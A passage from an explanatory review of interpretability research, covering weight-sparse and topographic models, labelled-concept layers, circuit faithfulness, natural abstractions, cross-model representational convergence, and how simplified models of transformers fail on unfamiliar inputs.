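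For example, if removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it only where the rule applies removes 8 of them, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. A rule had to recover at least 75%, apply to no more than half the text, and keep working on new text. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed. A fairer comparison used a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. The figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore made weights much easier to explain, but most still had no short explanation that passed. Among weights with large effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models.

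### Removing weights after training

Deleting most of the weights from an ordinary trained network would take much less work. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this on transformers that classify images. Deleting 70% of one model's weights doubled a measure of the wiring's modularity, from 0.27 to 0.54, and deleting 90% raised it to 1.03.

Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class of image, such as alligators. In the original model, the average circuit contained 15% of the nodes. After the model was pruned by the same method and trained further, the average circuit was larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The circuits contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

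Comparing Zhang's networks with OpenAI's shows that sparse, modular wiring does not guarantee simpler decisions. It does not prove that sparsity has to be present during training, because Zhang's networks were far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest ones and performed a different task. Zhang also cites a study in which image classifiers trained to have clustered wiring had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

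### Putting similar units side by side

Neighbouring neurons in the brain often respond to similar things. *Topoformer* (2025) suggests that this makes the brain easier to interpret, in one respect, than ordinary artificial networks, whose units are in no particular order. Several groups have therefore trained "topographic" models, in which nearby units also tend to respond to similar things.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, put the 784 output units of each attention and MLP layer on a 28 × 28 grid. During training they added a penalty for each layer,

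spatial loss = ½(1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units are correlated, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is lowest when nearby units behave alike and distant ones do not.

Clusters that responded more strongly to nouns or to verbs appeared on the grid, as they do in human brain scans, although the researchers had not trained the model on brain data. On a scale where 1 means perfect clustering, the model scored 0.48 and an ordinary model scored 0.11. When the researchers blurred the activations to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scan, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60. Blurring alone can therefore make a disorganised network look fairly organised, so smooth maps of the brain may also make it look more organised than it is.

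The model scored 0.71 on a grammar test, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model, but did slightly better on a set of other language tasks. The clusters make it easier to find units that respond to nouns, but showing that the model needs those units to process nouns would take an experiment that switched them off.

A neat map also doesn't guarantee a simpler computation. Some earlier methods rearranged the units of a finished network, which leaves its computation unchanged. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) instead used topographic training, which rewarded networks whose weights, laid out on a sheet, resembled a blurred copy of that sheet. Networks with smoother maps had lower-dimensional activity, as measured by the participation ratio, so fewer variables could summarise it. Small language models trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones, but an image classifier's accuracy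 fell by 25% at the strongest setting.

### Experts with names

Another way to copy the brain is to give the network separate parts for different kinds of thinking. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025), each layer of a language model has four experts, named after brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one of them.

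The researchers made four identical copies of every layer from an existing model to serve as experts. They trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples in which another AI model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it, then trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without these labels, and the experts largely kept their specialities.

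The researchers removed one expert at a time to test whether the names matched what the experts did. Removing the logic expert made the model much worse at two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert made it slightly better at them. Removing the language expert made it worse on every benchmark. The model needed several experts for some sets of reasoning puzzles, so the experts were only partly specialised.

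The researchers also used tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in people. The test for demanding reasoning identified the logic expert. The test for thinking about other minds was much less successful at identifying the social expert, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples. The language test identified the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The logic expert's label is therefore better supported than the others.

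The specialised models matched or outperformed similar models trained on the same data without assigned specialities, so assigning specialities did little harm to performance here. The largest was built on a base model of only 3 billion parameters.

Separate experts do not necessarily develop clear specialities. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, which uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time, alongside a shared expert. According to the paper's subtitle, the model's apparent modularity "mostly dissolves" under a causal test.

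### Labelled concepts

Guide Labs trained its language model, Steerling-8B, to use concepts that people had names for, as the company describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). An automated system labelled over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict these labels as well as the text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

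A concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens. According to *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), a company post updated in March 2026, each score is a sum of three parts:

score = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The model learned the roughly 100,000 discovered concepts without labels, and the residual holds whatever the concepts miss. Suppose the word "lease" has a score of 5, with 3 from a concept for tenancy law, 1 from discovered concepts and 1 from the residual. Suppressing the tenancy concept lowers the score to 2.

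This breakdown is exact, but it covers only the last step. It can show that tenancy law contributed to the word "lease", but not how the transformer layers below computed that tenancy law was relevant. Most of the model's computation happens in those layers.

Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than additional training on 10,000 labelled examples did. This is good evidence that the concepts affect what the model writes. But many harmful outputs remained, so a list of the concepts a company has blocked would not be enough to show that a model is safe.

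### What readability costs

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The difference in training makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale.

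Weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues, who made the estimate, do not expect them ever to match frontier models. The difference makes sense because weight sparsity constrains every connection, while Steerling-8B constrains one step near the end and leaves the transformer fairly free. Steerling-8B therefore doesn't show that engineers could make a whole model readable with so little extra computation.

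Some of the drawbacks of sparsity may be avoidable. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training data are limited, sparse language models can match dense ones with about an eighth to a tenth of the training computation. But these models were built for efficiency, so they are not necessarily readable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of MLP neurons that can be active at once, rather than the number of weights. Its neurons were highly monosemantic, and moderately wider layers could make up for the loss in performance.

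Scale remains a problem for weight sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million parameters, but at least a tenth of their weights are nonzero. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Researchers might avoid the inefficiency of sparse models by using one to explain a dense model rather than replace it. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from small models.

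### Does it help to copy the brain?

Brain-inspired training gives some evidence that a network's layout matters. On one toy problem, Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary sparsity penalty produced a fairly sparse network with no clear modules. When they also penalized long connections and swapped neurons to shorten them, the network formed two parallel modules and had a lower error than with the sparsity penalty alone.

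The clearest circuits come from OpenAI's transformers, which have no brain-like layout. The topographic models are more brain-like, but there is less evidence about what their clusters do. In the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, the labelled examples may matter more than the resemblance to the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues say the same method could divide a model by technical field or by language. If experts for chemistry and law passed the removal tests equally well, the brain would be a useful source of categories but not essential to the method.

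*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, describes a language model whose connections strengthen as it processes text, much as Hebb proposed for synapses, and whose activations are sparse and never negative. The developers report that particular connections strengthen when particular concepts come up, and that the model performs about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size.

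Even if these connections prove to be reliable labels, it would be hard to attribute that to the brain-like design as a whole, because Dorrell and colleagues' theory suggests that non-negative activations and a penalty on activity can be enough to give variables their own neurons. To find out which design features matter, researchers would have to remove them one at a time and compare how readable the resulting models are.

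Overall, the evidence for sparsity and labelled training is stronger than the evidence for brain-likeness. The brain has been a good source of ideas for both methods, but a network can use them without resembling a brain.

### Computation outside the description

A readable part of a network can also be misleading if other parts do some of the work attributed to it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories, confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models, and then checked whether the circuits worked the way the models did.

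In one task, the model reads "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should continue with "him". The prompts used to find the circuits always contained one male and one female name, so matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second both gave the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the circuits followed that rule and got these prompts wrong.

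Drori's search also built a circuit for a nonsense task that the model presumably never does, which was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun.

This can happen because switching off the rest of the network is itself a large change. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit add 5 and −5 to the score of a word. Their effects cancel, so switching off both leaves the score unchanged, but switching off only one changes it by 5. A search that always switches off both will never reveal that the circuit depends on this cancellation.

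A reader of Drori's post suggested a harder test, in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep and an adversary then chooses which of the others to switch off to maximize the error. In the example, the adversary would expose the problem by switching off only one of the two nodes. The adversary needs some limits, or it could exploit random noise to make even a faithful circuit fail the test.

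Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. Drori also set the disabled nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' explanation of the bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. But a model built to be readable still needs the same tests as any other, because sparse wiring makes both true and false explanations easier to read.

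## Are abstractions found in the system or imposed on it?

Drori's search produced a tidy circuit for a task that the model presumably never does, so the circuit came from the search, not the model. One can also ask whether more successful simplifications come from the model or from the method used to find them. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two general views. A realist thinks that the world has its own structure, which good descriptions capture. A pragmatist judges a description by how useful it is for some purpose, and expects different purposes to need different descriptions.

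### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has worked out a realist position in some detail. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he claims that in most physical systems, only a small summary of what happens in one place matters for predicting what happens far away. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as trees and cars, and that many kinds of learner, including artificial ones, will settle on roughly the same summaries.

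In a sealed flask of gas, for example, collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their directions. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an error of a billionth of a degree in one molecule's direction would grow to a whole degree after nine collisions. Measurements of the molecules' starting positions therefore soon become useless for predicting their paths. But collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the flask. These are enough to calculate the temperature and pressure, and little else about the gas matters to someone across the room.

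Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must also be available to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The first condition means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. The second means that either one is enough to work out Λ. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of a gas. Either portion is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in the other.

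If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, as long as Bob's variable also accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Bob's variable must account for the temperature, for example, because both portions of gas carry it. No other kind of variable gives this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from either one alone.

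The theorem tolerates some error. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

But the theorem does not show that natural latents exist in any particular case, and it assumes that the agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Commenters on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* doubted that people agree even this much. One accepted that the world has useful abstractions but doubted that it has a unique set, since rival scientific schools describe the same things differently. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining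 a third island, besides their origin and destination, and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes does not exist.

Wentworth replies that people with different needs will use different natural abstractions, and that a tribe on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people's intuitive concepts of snow will not differ only slightly. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. The account is plausible for "snow", but less so for a concept such as justice, which probably depends on human instincts and history as well as on the things it describes.

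The hypothesis is also mainly about the world a network learns about. A network could have exactly our concept of temperature and still compute it in a complicated way. For the network itself to have natural abstractions, its distant parts would have to affect one another only through small summaries, as the rooms do in Simon's building.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If Wentworth is right, networks with different designs and training data should come to represent things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening and that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

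They measured similarity by comparing neighbours. For a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, one list contains the ten photographs that a vision model represents most similarly. The other contains the ten photographs whose captions a language model represents most similarly to the lighthouse's caption. If three photographs appear on both lists, the score is 0.3. The final score is the average over all the photographs.

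Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, though the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. One is what the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a goal is, the fewer solutions it has. A network that has to do many things well therefore has fewer ways to represent the world. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge a less interesting reason, which is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people.

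Later tests weakened the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. This is partly because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so chance alone will give the larger models a closer best match.

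Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counting only similarity above that baseline. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

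Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how many items are compared. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) with up to 15 million items instead of 1,024. For one vision model and one language model, their agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many pictures available, the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with cars of the same make in any pose. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed about the same.

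*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces at least part of this fall to the fixed number of neighbours. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than one in a million of 15 million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% at every dataset size, the score stayed stable. The most natural reading is that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. This difference remained when the captions were richer, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to fully explain it.

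Shared categories offer some support for Wentworth, whose examples are mostly broad categories such as trees. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that networks could also share categories because they all learned the same spurious correlation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that networks could share a concept that people do not have, so shared concepts do not guarantee that people can understand the networks.

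### Similarity to brains

Brains learn from different data and by different means than AI models do, so similarity between models and brains is a stronger test than similarity between models. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Zeng, 2025) compared over 600 models with human brain activity. Models that performed better were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, this similarity rose before performance did. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that match human brain scans more closely are also more similar to one another.

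Bosch and colleagues accept that the similarities are real but explain them differently. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from biology, where it means the world as a particular animal perceives it (bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red). They argue that two systems develop similar representations where their inputs, goals and resources overlap, and different ones elsewhere.

The two accounts explain the remaining differences in different ways. If every capable system is approaching the same representation, differences should be mostly noise or signs of incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues argue that many are systematic. For example, most conventionally trained image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. Models also rarely match a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity does. This evidence favours partial overlap for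 current systems. It does not settle what much more capable systems would do, and Bosch and colleagues do not claim it does.

### Do two networks share an interpretation?

Two networks can represent the same things and still process them differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds better evidence that networks share algorithms than that they share representations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test for a shared algorithm without having to specify it.

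They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, so each variant should still use the same algorithm. Then they check whether each network's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, which means the test can't distinguish the two networks.

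Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, but 0.01 with the two that looked for duplicates.

They then tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The average scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that traced the circuits and found a different one in each family. Two Pythia models shared an interpretation although one was about 17 times as large as the other, so researchers might be able to study the smaller one and apply the results to the larger.

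An interpretation that recurs across models of such different sizes is less likely to be an accident of one analysis. But the method relies on circuits that researchers have already found, because it can't be applied without knowing which parts matter for the task. A shared interpretation also need not be the only one, since even tiny networks can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests. The results also show that the task did not determine the algorithm, though the contravariance principle allows this when a task is easy.

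### Chirimuuta's objection

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the success of a simplification does not show that the brain itself is simple. Neuroscientists simplify because they could not otherwise study something so complicated, and they choose simplifications that serve their purposes. Similarly, a road map leaves out hedges because drivers do not need them, and its usefulness does not show that the county has no hedges.

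Some evidence from neuroscience fits this argument well. Experimenters often simplify the animal's situation before they simplify the data, for example by holding its head still and showing it a small set of images. Activity in the mouse visual cortex appeared to have about a tenth as many dimensions when the analysis used only a few of the images, so a researcher who had shown the mice only those images might have concluded that the cortex was fairly simple.

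A realist can reply that the road map still has to show the roads correctly. Similarly, when researchers used a laser to move the bump of activity in the fly's heading ring, the bump behaved as the ring model predicted, which would be surprising if nothing in the fly corresponded to the model's variable. This result supports the claim that the fly's brain has a ring attractor, but not the much larger claim that the rest of the brain is equally simple, which is the claim Chirimuuta's argument counts against.

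### Runnable abstractions

Another reply is that an abstraction can belong to the brain without being simple enough for a person to understand. Cao and Yamins describe deep networks as "runnable abstractions" of the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that recognise objects. A deep network leaves out most of the biology, but researchers can run it on a new image and compare its activations with the responses of real neurons. On this view, operations in the network correspond at an abstract level to activities in the brain.

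Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe the debate over whether deep neural networks explain vision or only predict it. They cite a 2019 study in which a network predicted neurons' responses to unfamiliar images much better than traditional models did, but they treat prediction and explanation as different aims. They also cite Chirimuuta, among others, for the view that networks can be informative without being intelligible, for instance by showing how design choices affect performance.

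Colaço and colleagues recommend asking which features of the model a researcher attributes to the brain, and testing those. A mismatch between the number of units in a layer and the number of neurons in a brain area does not matter, because nobody thinks the two are equal. Many researchers do think that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but a 2022 study counts against this. In that study, activity from even the earlier visual areas could replace the network's own activity only when the researchers fed it into one of the later layers.

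This approach makes the dispute between realists and pragmatists easier to test, because a single model can be accurate about some features but not others. But as with other AI models of the brain, researchers would still have to explain the network itself.

### Simplified models on new inputs

A simplification that captures something in the system should still describe the system on inputs not used to find it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying small transformers and comparing each with its simplified version on familiar and unfamiliar data.

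Researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly matched brackets, such as "([]){}". There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. They did this almost perfectly even for arrangements of brackets that weren't in the training data, and with about 75% accuracy when the nesting was deeper than in training.

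An attention layer compares a vector for the current token, called a query, with vectors for the earlier tokens, called keys, to determine which tokens to draw information from. The second attention layer used these to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys with a method closely related to principal component analysis. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. Its predictions often differed from the original's on new arrangements, where the original was still almost always right.

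The simplified version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail. If the open brackets are at depths 1 and 2, knowing that the correct one has an even depth is enough to find it. If they are at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same information leaves two candidates. The familiar test strings were much shorter than most of the training strings, so coarse information was more often enough.

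A different simplification led to the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it over several. The simplified model matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated what the original could do.

They found a similar problem in somewhat larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. When the researchers reduced it to 16 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java but as little as 61% on the other languages. Testing on more deeply nested Java caused no such drop.

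These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one attention head at a time. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might also have helped. But methods that keep the directions with the most variance are likely to miss rare features. If a feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and it is present on a fraction p of inputs, its variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a feature present on half of inputs and about 0.001 for one present on one input in a thousand. By this measure, the rare feature is about 250 times less important, even if it completely determines the answer whenever it appears.

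Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Early research tested the retina with simple patterns of bars and grids. Ölveczky and others later found retinal neurons that these patterns could not have revealed, because the neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### Which inputs to test

In a post of 14 November 2026, testingthewaters raised this issue about Goodfire's finding that most neurons have one main function. The choice of texts matters a great deal because researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. An explanation that works on ordinary text may add little to what someone could predict by reading the prompt.

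The post suggests harder tests, using patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, strings of random words, or odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour. It also suggests using the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasise in training, and prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The post reports no experiments, so it does not show that Goodfire's descriptions would fail these tests. But Friedman and colleagues' results are a good reason to check, because their simplified models also looked accurate until the data changed.

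Averages can hide such failures. Goodfire switched off most of a model's weaker neuron activations and found that the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that is an average increase of 0.058 per token. The loss could have risen slightly on every token, or by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the rest. The second case would matter much more if those tokens determined whether the model helped with a cyberattack.

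Testing more ordinary text is an inefficient way to find rare failures. A description that is wrong on 3 inputs in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 random tests, since 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the model received a million similar prompts a day, the description would be wrong on about 300 of them. People trying to misuse a model also look for the unusual prompts that work, rather than choosing prompts at random, and may use them repeatedly.

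A description fitted to ordinary text may be good enough for searching a model's neurons or explaining a typical answer. But to support a claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to choose unusual inputs and test the description on them without refitting it.
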